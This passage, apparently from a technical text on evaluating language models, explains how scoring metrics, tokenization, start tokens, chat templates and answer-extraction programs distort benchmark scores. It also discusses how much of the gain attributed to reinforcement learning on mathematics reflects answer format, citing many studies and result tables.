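When a score stays at chance in small models and then climbs in larger ones, an ability seems to appear suddenly. Researchers call such abilities *emergent*. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly.

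Free writing shows the effect most clearly. Suppose that a correct answer has ten tokens, and that a model gives each of them the same probability:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

The token probability rises in equal steps, but the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Multiple-choice accuracy has the same problem, but less severely, which is why the probability of the correct answer worked much better for Qian and colleagues' small models.

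But changing the measure doesn't remove every threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Models with the same loss had about the same benchmark scores, whatever their size. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The average probability of the correct choice also stayed flat up to that point.

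When binding fails completely, we should expect the average probability of the correct letter to stay at chance. Suppose a model gives A 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10% on every question, whatever the options are. If each letter is correct equally often, the average is (40 + 30 + 20 + 10)/4 = 25%. The model may be learning more science, but no measure based on its letter probabilities, even a smooth one, can detect this.

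Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, where lower is better. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). This score did improve before the threshold, but they caution that a lower score doesn't always mean progress on the task. For example, on a balanced four-option test, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every letter 25% has a score of 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by losing its preference for A, without learning to answer any of the questions.

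Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score. When they switched to cloze scoring and still measured accuracy, the rise was smoother. So for lettered tests, changing the format can matter more than changing the measure.

Format alone can't easily explain why the models Du and colleagues tested improved steadily from the start on RACE, the reading test, while their MMLU scores were still at chance. Both tests are multiple-choice, and Du and colleagues describe the prompts as similar, so models that couldn't use the format should have failed both. They suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge from outside the prompt, whereas RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer. Some of the delay on MMLU in their models may therefore have come from a real lack of knowledge.

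Chance during training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. On an addition task that tested whether models could handle longer numbers, the results fell into two separate groups instead of clustering around an average. To check whether exact matching had caused the split, the researchers replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each correct answer, but the two groups remained. On a task like this, one small model's failure may be weak evidence about other models of the same size.

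Sharp jumps are also hard to find when researchers look at many models together. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and of 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the classic sudden transition. Individual model families could still have jumps. If each family learns to use answer letters at a different size, depending on its training data, scores can rise gradually across all the models combined.

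## How the prompt and the answer are split into tokens

Letter and cloze scoring both compare the probabilities of particular tokens, so a score also depends on which tokens the program looks up. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers attach a space to whatever follows it, so a letter after a space is a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token number 35 and " D" is token number 423. The model assigns each a separate probability and has to learn from training that they mean much the same thing.

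### Two prompts that look alike

Lettered prompts usually end with "Answer:". An evaluator can stop there and score letters that include the space, or add the space to the prompt and score bare letters. Below, each pair of brackets holds one token and ␣ stands for a space:

```
Option in the list:  [B] [.] [␣iron]

Prompt 1 ends:  [Answer] [:]         Scored for iron:  [␣B]
Prompt 2 ends:  [Answer] [:] [␣]     Scored for iron:  [B]
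```

With the answer filled in, both prompts read "Answer: B". Prompt 2 has the advantage that the scored token is identical to the label in the list, while Prompt 1 benefits from splitting "Answer: B" as the tokenizer would, so the model has seen this split in training. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found both conventions in published research, and even within a single evaluation toolkit, Lighteval.

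The space at the end of prompt 2 causes what *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the partial token problem, where the prompt stops partway through a token the model expects. The paper illustrates this with Llama 3.2 1B and the text "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2%. In training, " processing" was always a single token, so "g" never followed the tokens " process" and "in". Similarly, a separate space token suggests that no ordinary word or letter comes next, because the tokenizer would have joined the space to it.

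Letter scoring should reduce the damage, since all four letters lose probability together and the program only compares them with one another. The loss can still change which letter scores highest if some letters lose more than others.

### How much the space changes a score

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the difference on MMLU for 15 models, without worked examples. They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with 80% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 10 points.

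| Model | Accuracy, "A" | Accuracy, " A" | Calibration error, "A" | Calibration error, " A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65% | 24.39% | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25% | 38.88% | 2.16 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.70% | 60.05% | 12.83 | 11.98 |
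| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38% | 70.99% | 2.88 | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28% | 68.73% | 4.19 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17% | 71.31% | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.28% | 77.66% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16% | 76.64% | 1.47 | 1.16 |
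| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Every model scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token, by an average of 1.0 point. The gain was statistically significant for all but Gemma 3 12B and the base version of Mistral 7B. Though small, it changed which model ranked first, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with bare letters to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space included. Calibration error fell to about a quarter of its previous value for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and to a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose slightly for three models.

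These results don't show that small models are affected more. On MMLU, the nine models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 1.3 points and the five larger ones 0.5 points. But the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, had the biggest gains on any benchmark. It gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag and rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The only small model, GPT Neo 2.7B, stayed just below the chance level of 25% with either token. Its calibration error probably fell only because it became less confident in its guesses.

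The gain may be larger when the test is harder. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.5 points on the ordinary English test, 3.5 when the options came before the question, and 4.3 in Chinese, and it scored lower in the last two settings than in the first. With step-by-step reasoning, the gain shrank to half a point and was not significant. Even the larger gains are far too small to explain a case like Pythia-1B on ARC-Easy, where using letters lowered the score by 39 points.

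### Putting a space in the list

OLMES removes the mismatch in prompt 1 by adding a space before each label in the list, so the options in the Earth's core prompt begin with " A." and " B.". Each label is then the same token as the corresponding scored answer, and the prompt still ends without a trailing space.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried a spaced list with Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to separate the two advantages:

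| Labels in the list | Score for "A" | Score for " A" |
|---|---|---|
| Without a space | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| With a space | 61.89% | 63.25% |

The tokens match in the top left and bottom right cells, but both scores for " A" are higher than both scores for "A". The natural split after the colon therefore matters more for this model than matching tokens. The model can evidently connect "B" in the list with " B" in the answer. A small model with weak symbol binding might find that connection harder and benefit more from OLMES's extra space, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

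Using numbers as labels avoids the choice. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so the final token is the same under both conventions, and the model scored 62.21% either way.

### When an answer splits differently in context

Cloze scoring has a related problem because the program has to join an answer to a prompt. It can tokenize the two separately or together, and in general

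tokens(prompt) + tokens(answer) ≠ tokens(prompt + answer)

Tokenizing the prompt and answer separately gives a different result from tokenizing them together whenever a token would span the join. This is easy to avoid in English. Tokenizers split text before each space, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space also ends at a token boundary. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer.

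Xu and colleagues measured the harm by asking models to repeat a sentence from the prompt and supplying the beginning of the repetition. In one version, the supplied text stopped at the end of a word but in the middle of a token. In the other, they moved the end back to a token boundary. On Chinese text, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15.4% of the time in the first version and 93.9% in the second. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 17.8% and 96.6% in German, where compound words cause the same problem. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how its tokenizer usually splits text, and so assigns a lower probability to the unusual continuation.

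On a Chinese cloze test that cuts sentences at word boundaries, a model could therefore assign very low probabilities to correct endings. One remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate text that begins with the removed characters. It raised Qwen3-32B to 99.1% in Chinese. ByteSampler, an exact method that considers every valid way of splitting the end of the prompt, reached 100%.

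Unusual splits *within* a prompt can also lower scores, by amounts that vary between models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split the text of ARC-Easy at random places instead of the usual ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.2 points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 12.6 and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct lost 37.0, although all three are about the same size.

### The missing start-of-text token

Many models are trained with a special token at the start of every text. It has no content, but the model can learn to depend on it. Each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when it has nothing useful to copy. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, from which it copies almost nothing. Without that token, the head mixes in irrelevant information from other tokens.

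The same study trained models of about 0.12 billion parameters with and without a fixed start token. Removing the token from a model trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. For a model trained without it, adding or omitting the token made practically no difference. Whether developers train with the token matters little, as long as they test the model the same way. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), two models that differed in this respect scored 68.7% and 68.6% on ARC-Easy after the longer of two training runs.

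Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran released models on Wikipedia text with and without the token. They report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Model | With start token | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 9.07 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
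| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |

Omitting the start token thus severely harms some models and doesn't affect others, and within the Gemma 2 family it harms the larger model more. These effects were measured in perplexity rather than test accuracy, but the error has affected published test scores too. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, a discussion on the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking), the user saishf pointed out that the model scored lower there than on another leaderboard, and a second user noticed a mathematics score of 0. The leaderboard's staff traced the problem to a missing start token and ran the tests again. OLMES specifies adding the token for any model that requires it.

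### Chat templates that stop too early

Instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that encloses the user's message and opens the reply. If the template ends without the space or line break that comes before a reply, the model has to produce it first, and the scoring program reads the model's scores for the answer one token too early.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B by comparing the probabilities of five numbers as the first token of the reply. On 64 items, Falcon's most probable first token was a space 35 times and a line break 29 times, so it was never one of the numbers. Mistral's was a space 30 times. When the researchers supplied that space, a digit became the most probable token.

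### Checking the total probability

The final score doesn't show any of these errors, because the program always picks the most probable of the tokens it compares. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of those tokens before comparing them. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives " B" a probability of 60% and the other three spaced letters a combined 30%, but the program looks up the bare letters, which total 0.02%. A sum of 0.02% instead of 90% shows that the program is comparing the wrong tokens.

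Their own prompt shows how extreme the problem can get. It quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly after seeing only a short note, and offered the numbers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Many models began by answering the quoted question. The researchers then tried opening the reply for the model with "Out of 100 such readers, about":

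| Model | Total for the five numbers | Total after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 39% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000000000003% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.000001% | 99.999% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0003% | 99% |

These are medians over 64 items for instruction-tuned models. The only small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had the highest total before the fix, so this error is not specific to small models either.

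Guo and colleagues treat a median total below 50% as a warning. The evaluator should then look at the most probable token overall. A letter with a space before it suggests that the wrong version of the label was scored. A bare space or line break suggests a problem with how the prompt ends, and a word such as "The" suggests that the model is starting a sentence. The threshold suits letters and other short fixed answers, but not cloze scoring, where the total is normally low.

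Comparing the probabilities of two answer options can be informative even when their total is low. In another test, three Qwen3 models had to judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.000005%, but comparing their probabilities still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time.

A high total can also mislead. In one test of rating prompts, Guo and colleagues added a space before each of five numerical ratings, and the total for Qwen3-4B rose from 0.001% to 99%. But the tokenizer had split every rating into a space and a digit, so all five now began with the same token, and a program that reads only the first token could not distinguish them. The evaluator must therefore also check that the options begin with different tokens in context. A high total also does not rule out a binding failure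 like that of the 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

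## Reading the answer out of generated text

Most tests of reasoning let the model write freely, usually showing its working, and use a second program to find the final answer in the text. The evaluator no longer has to decide whether to score a letter with or without its leading space. But the model can lose points because of how it writes or because the program misreads the answer.

### From a response to a mark

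Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, examined a typical procedure on 36 instruction-tuned models and 15 benchmarks. It has four steps:

1. The prompt asks the question and tells the model to conclude with "Final answer: X", where X is the letter of the correct choice or the computed solution.
2. The model writes until it ends its response or reaches a length limit, here 2,048 tokens.
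3. The program searches for the phrase "Final answer:" and takes the text that follows it.
4. The program compares this text with the answer key. On multiple-choice questions the two must be identical. On mathematics, a tool called Math-Verify checks whether the two expressions are equal.

Many programs add fallback rules after the third step. The mathematics program in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) first looks for the requested marker. If the marker is missing, it looks for a boxed expression, a number or a concluding phrase. It removes differences in spacing, units and notation before comparing answers.

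A response can fail at any of these steps. In the invented examples below, the first five responses answer the question about the Earth's core, whose key is B. The last answers the coat puzzle, whose key is 1.50.

| Response | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The core is mostly iron. | The answer is right, but the required phrase is missing. |
| Let's go through the options. Basalt is a volcanic rock that | The response reaches the length limit. |
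| Iron is a metal. Iron is a metal. Iron is a metal. (and so on) | The model repeats itself until it reaches the limit. |
| Final answer: A. No, basalt is in the crust. Final answer: B | A program that takes the first answer reads A, and one that takes the last reads B. |
| Final answer: B) iron | The program takes "B) iron", which is not identical to "B". |
| Final answer: 3/2 dollars | A program that compares characters doesn't recognize 3/2 as 1.50. |

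Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give two real examples. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was asked what "the ISA" is in a passage about psychology. It correctly wrote that it is Identity Structure Analysis and explained it in a full sentence, but left out the phrase "Final answer", so the program found nothing. The larger Falcon 3 7B solved a geometry problem and included the phrase. It then put the correct number, 45, inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. The program found this answer but failed to match it to 45.

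### When the program finds no answer

To measure such errors, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large language model compare each response with the correct answer, ignoring the format. Eleven people labelled a sample of 3,212 responses, and their labels matched the model's 97.5% of the time.

A parsing failure occurs when the program finds no answer. Larger models tend to have fewer of them. On ARC-Challenge, EuroLLM 1.7B had parsing failures on 97.6% of the questions and EuroLLM 9B on 0.0%. But sometimes the larger model has more. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had parsing failures on 47.4% of the questions and the one with 1 billion on 26.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates were 21.2% for Apertus 70B and 4.9% for Apertus 8B. One possible reason is that the larger models wrote longer explanations and reached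 the limit more often.

A parsing failure lowers a model's score only if its answer was correct, so the next table also shows how many percentage points each model lost on ARC-Challenge compared with the judge's verdicts. A negative loss means the model scored higher under the program than under the judge.

| Model | Parsing failures | Points lost because the program found no answer | Points lost in the comparison with the key |
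|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 98.4% | 22.9 | 0.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 6.7% | 1.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 5.0% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 28.2 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.1% | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 19.5 |

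EuroLLM 1.7B lost 29.8 points in all. The program could read only 2.4% of its responses, so it can't have given the model a score above 2.4%. The true score must therefore be between 29.8% and 32.2%, not far above the chance level of 25%. The same calculation for SmolLM2-135M gives 23.2% to 24.8%. A better reader would therefore raise these scores from near zero only to about chance, so the models' almost complete failure to follow the format hid no visible knowledge.

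That still doesn't prove that SmolLM2-135M has no relevant knowledge, because a judge can only assess the answer the model wrote. The prompt listed the options with letters and asked for a letter, so the model also had to match its answer to the right letter. Abbas and colleagues had found that this model's accuracy on ARC-Easy falls to chance when it has to use letters, and a better method of extracting answers from the text can't fix that.

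### Answers that the program finds but rejects

SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest loss in the table, 57.2 points, even though it always wrote the required phrase, so parsing was not the problem. On ARC-Easy it lost 79.2 points, which means it answered at least 79.2% of the questions correctly but the program gave it at most 20.8%, less than random guessing would have scored. The model probably lost these points because it wrote the option's text after the letter, as in "B) iron". The program takes everything after the phrase, so an exact comparison with "B" fails.

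An evaluator who monitored only parsing failures would have seen a rate of 0.0% and missed the errors. Using a better reader only when the pattern search fails would also leave wrongly extracted answers uncorrected. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 0.21-billion-parameter classifier to judge responses, using about a million examples labelled by the large judge. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern program agreed with the large judge 88.8% of the time and the classifier 97.7%. Using the classifier only after parsing failures raised agreement only to 90.5%, because most of the program's errors occurred on answers it had found.

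Mathematics shows more plainly how the loss depends on ability. These are results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

| Model | Parsing failures | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.2% | 1.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 52.3% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 34.5% | 33.0 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 77.7% | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 84.9% | 28.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 54.1% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.1% | 73.1 |

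Three of the small models wrote more than half of their responses in a form the program couldn't read, but lost at most 4 points because nearly all of those responses were wrong anyway. Qwen3-0.6B, Falcon 3 1B and Llama 3 1B lost far more. Llama 3 70B, which solves most of the problems but rarely writes the phrase, lost the most by far. As with letter scoring, a model loses most when it is very capable but can't or doesn't use the format.

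The format instruction can also change the model's answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which allowed only "Final answer: X", with the usual prompt, which let the model reason first. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the models averaged 43.1% with the strict prompt and 73.6% with the usual one. The strict prompt makes the answer easier to find, but it removes the working that many models need. On CoQA, a test of questions about passages, scores were 10 points lower even with the usual prompt than with no format instruction, because the prompt required the exact wording of the passage.

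### Repetition, length and more complicated formats

Some tasks require an answer of more than one phrase. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, asked seven models to list the medical facts in hospital notes in JSON, XML or YAML, formats that other software can read. They counted a response as a success if a standard program could read it, whether or not the facts were right.

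| Model size | Readable responses |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion | 80.9% |
| 8 billion | 82.6% |
| 14 billion | 90.3% |

What the prompt asked for made more difference than model size. When the prompt asked for any relevant information, Llama-3.2-3B produced readable JSON 73.8% of the time and readable YAML 29.9% of the time. When the prompt asked only for medications, symptoms or demographic details, those rates were 94.4% and 75.1%. The larger Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Llama-3.2-3B in both formats when asked for any relevant information.

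Neveditsin and colleagues also sorted the failures into two kinds. In the first, the program found no structured answer at all. These cases made up 19% of the failures of the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and 2.4% of the failures of those with 14 billion. Most occurred because the model got stuck repeating itself. The models always chose the most probable next token, so once repeating a phrase became the most probable continuation, they kept repeating it. In the second kind, the model wrote a list with a mistake in it, such as a blood pressure of 128/68 without the necessary quotation marks. A person could easily read most of these lists.

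Raising the length limit can recover correct answers that were cut off only because the response was long. In their tests, Powers and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 4B, in which the model reasons at length before it responds, because the reasoning could use up most of the limit before the final answer. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that lowering the limit reduced the mathematics scores of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, especially on problems that need long solutions. But they also found that longer responses were more often wrong even when the model had finished them, so some of the responses that a limit cuts off would have been wrong with any limit.

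### Errors in the model's favour

A program can also give too much credit, most simply by dropping unreadable responses from the calculation. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the program can extract an answer from 40 responses, and 30 of those are correct. The score is 30% if unreadable responses count as wrong and 75% if they are dropped. The inflation is likely to be large, because models tend to write short, tidy answers to easy questions and to run into the length limit on hard ones. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, counts every unreadable response as wrong for this reason.

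Other programs pick a random option when they find no answer. If *u* is the share of unreadable responses and *n* the number of options, this adds

extra score = *u*/*n*

on average. For EuroLLM 1.7B on ARC-Challenge it would add 0.976/4, or 24.4 points. The model would then score about 25%, which looks like ordinary ignorance, and the parsing failures would disappear from view. They would be much easier to notice with a score near zero.

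Fallback rules cause subtler errors. A rule that accepts any capital letter from A to D can count the first word of "A metal core is likely" as the answer A. If the length limit cuts a response off, a rule that takes the last number can pick up an intermediate result, which sometimes matches the answer key by chance. Programs that detect refusals by keyword can misread responses in a similar way.

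A low rate of extraction failures can therefore be misleading. Powers and colleagues tested three models slightly above the size of a small model and reported wrong answers and extraction failures separately:

| Model | Advanced statistics | Calculus | Grade 8 mathematics | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 10.4% | 28.9% | 2.5% | 0.0% to 0.16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.7% | 86.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% |
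| Qwen3 4B | 97.4% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 0.0% |

They conclude that Phi-3 scored badly because its answers were wrong, not because the program could not read them. But a program that accepts any number as a last resort will nearly always find one, and that number may not be the model's answer.

Other results suggest that the comparison with the key may be rejecting some correct answers. Phi-3 got none of the 293 Grade 8 questions on functions, geometry and statistics right, although it solved more than a quarter of the calculus problems. All three models also did worse on Grade 8 mathematics than on advanced statistics. Powers and colleagues warn that their prompt may not have matched Phi-3's chat format. They did not inspect the responses, and reading a few dozen would probably explain the low scores.

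### The first token and the written answer

An evaluator can avoid extraction by comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of the response. Like any letter scoring, this method ranks the letters even if the response is more likely to start with a word. If A is slightly more probable than B as the first token, the program records A, even though an instruction-tuned model may be about to write "The correct answer is B."

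Xinpeng Wang and colleagues measured this disagreement in *"My Answer is C"* (2024). In the worst cases, the first-token choice differed from the written answer on more than 60% of the questions. Models trained heavily on conversation or safety were especially affected, since they often begin with words like "Sure" or refuse to answer. Adding an instruction to start with a letter did not eliminate the disagreement.

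Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared written answers with the log-probabilities of whole candidate answers, averaged over their 36 models:

| Benchmark | Log-probability | Written, answer only | Written, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% |

The models did much better when they wrote out their answers, even with prompts that allowed no reasoning, so reasoning can't explain most of the gap. The scoring rule may explain some of it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest log-probability and don't mention normalisation. Without it, long answers would be at a disadvantage. The averages include models of up to 70 billion parameters and don't show that every small model does better when it writes out its answers.

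When the two methods disagree, the written answer is the better guide to what a user will get, but not necessarily to the model's knowledge. A base model may never write an answer, and an evaluator can then test its knowledge only through the probabilities.

### How a template changes the starting point

The same problems affect claims about training. Since 2025, many researchers have tried to improve small models at mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. Because the program can only reward answers it can extract, training teaches the model to put answers in an extractable form as well as to get them right, and a higher score afterwards may come from either.

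The size of the gain depends on the score before training, and that score depends heavily on the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two base models with several prompts. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer between special tags. The Qwen template uses the chat markers of the Qwen models and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

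| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model seems unable to do any mathematics with the R1 template, but it scores 38.2% when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen developers trained these models on text in which answers directly follow questions, so any template makes the prompt less familiar.

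They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of three prompts. With a suitable set of practice problems, all three versions ended at about 40%. This makes it possible to divide up the gain:

| Prompt during training | Score before | Approximate gain | Part that the question alone would have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 32 points | 25 points |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 16 points | 9 points |
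| The question alone | 33.1% | 7 points | None |

By this calculation, almost four fifths of the gain with the R1 template, and more than half of the gain with the Qwen template, only restored what the model could do without a template. About 7 points of the gain remain. The restored part is not new mathematical ability, but not all of it comes from reading the answer correctly, because an unfamiliar template can also make a model reason badly or continue the text without answering.

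The choice of training problems supports this interpretation. With the Qwen template, the model did best after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much easier than those in the tests. Its test score nearly doubled, though grade-school problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics. With the R1 template, which fits the model badly, training on a narrow set of problems gave a lower final score.

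### What remains after a fairer comparison

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested many published models again under the same conditions. They used a suitable template and settings for each model, a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and several runs per test. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, reinforcement learning still brought clear gains over the base models:

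| Base model | Base | After reinforcement learning | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3% | 12.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 77.9% | 77.1% |

In the first two rows, the trained model is Oat-Zero by Liu and colleagues, and in the last two it comes from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. Ordinary instruction tuning did far better in the third row and about as well in the others.

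Even these gains may be overstated. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B each MATH-500 question alone, without a template, and it scored 61.8%, 10 points above the base score in the table. Measured from that score, its gain shrinks from about 22 points to about 12. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.0% without a template, which shrinks its gain from about 15 points to about 10. These corrections are rough because the two studies generated their responses differently, but they still leave a substantial gain for both models.

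The 3.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B is even harder to interpret. Lyu also tested this base model and found that almost all its responses ran to the length limit, so its failure to end its responses may account for much of the low score. The instruction-tuned version's 57.5% doesn't show how capable the base model was, because instruction tuning could have improved its mathematical ability too.

Some reported gains may come from chance rather than answer format. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several 1.5-billion-parameter models that started from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models and were trained further with reinforcement learning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but in the new tests Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the model it started from scored 28.7%. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and scores varied by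 several points between runs of the same model. Chance alone could have produced much of the original gain. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, did improve reliably, reaching 37.0%.

### The same answer in a different place

Reading the same responses with two different programs isolates the effect of the reading program. Lyu did this for models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, the model ended with a sentence that gave the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a program that looks only for boxes credits only the second.

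Lyu read all responses first with programs from public evaluation code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer with or without a box. The share of the gain that comes from format is

format share = (gain with the public program − gain with the second program) / (gain with the public program)

On the 500 ARC-Challenge questions in this example, the gain fell from 30.6 points to 9.8, a format share of 68%. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a format share of 82%. Before training, 26.6% of the readable responses contained a box, and afterwards 58.3% did. When the prompt asked for a box, the format share was still 79%.

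Lyu wrote the second program, so its rules could have favoured the base models. To check for this, Lyu had language models read a sample of 2,720 responses without seeing the answer key or the programs' results. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%.

Developers use these tests, which are outside mathematics, to claim that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general. On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable responses contained a box both before and after training, so programs that look only for boxes measured nearly the same gain, in points, as the second program. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues, because a second reader can recover answers that a program overlooked, but not answers that the model never gave because of an unsuitable template.

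The size of the effect may also differ for small models. Lyu tried to include Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its responses ran on without ending, and too few answers could be extracted. In a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training method, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already put its answer in a box when the prompt asked for one.

### Rewarding the format alone

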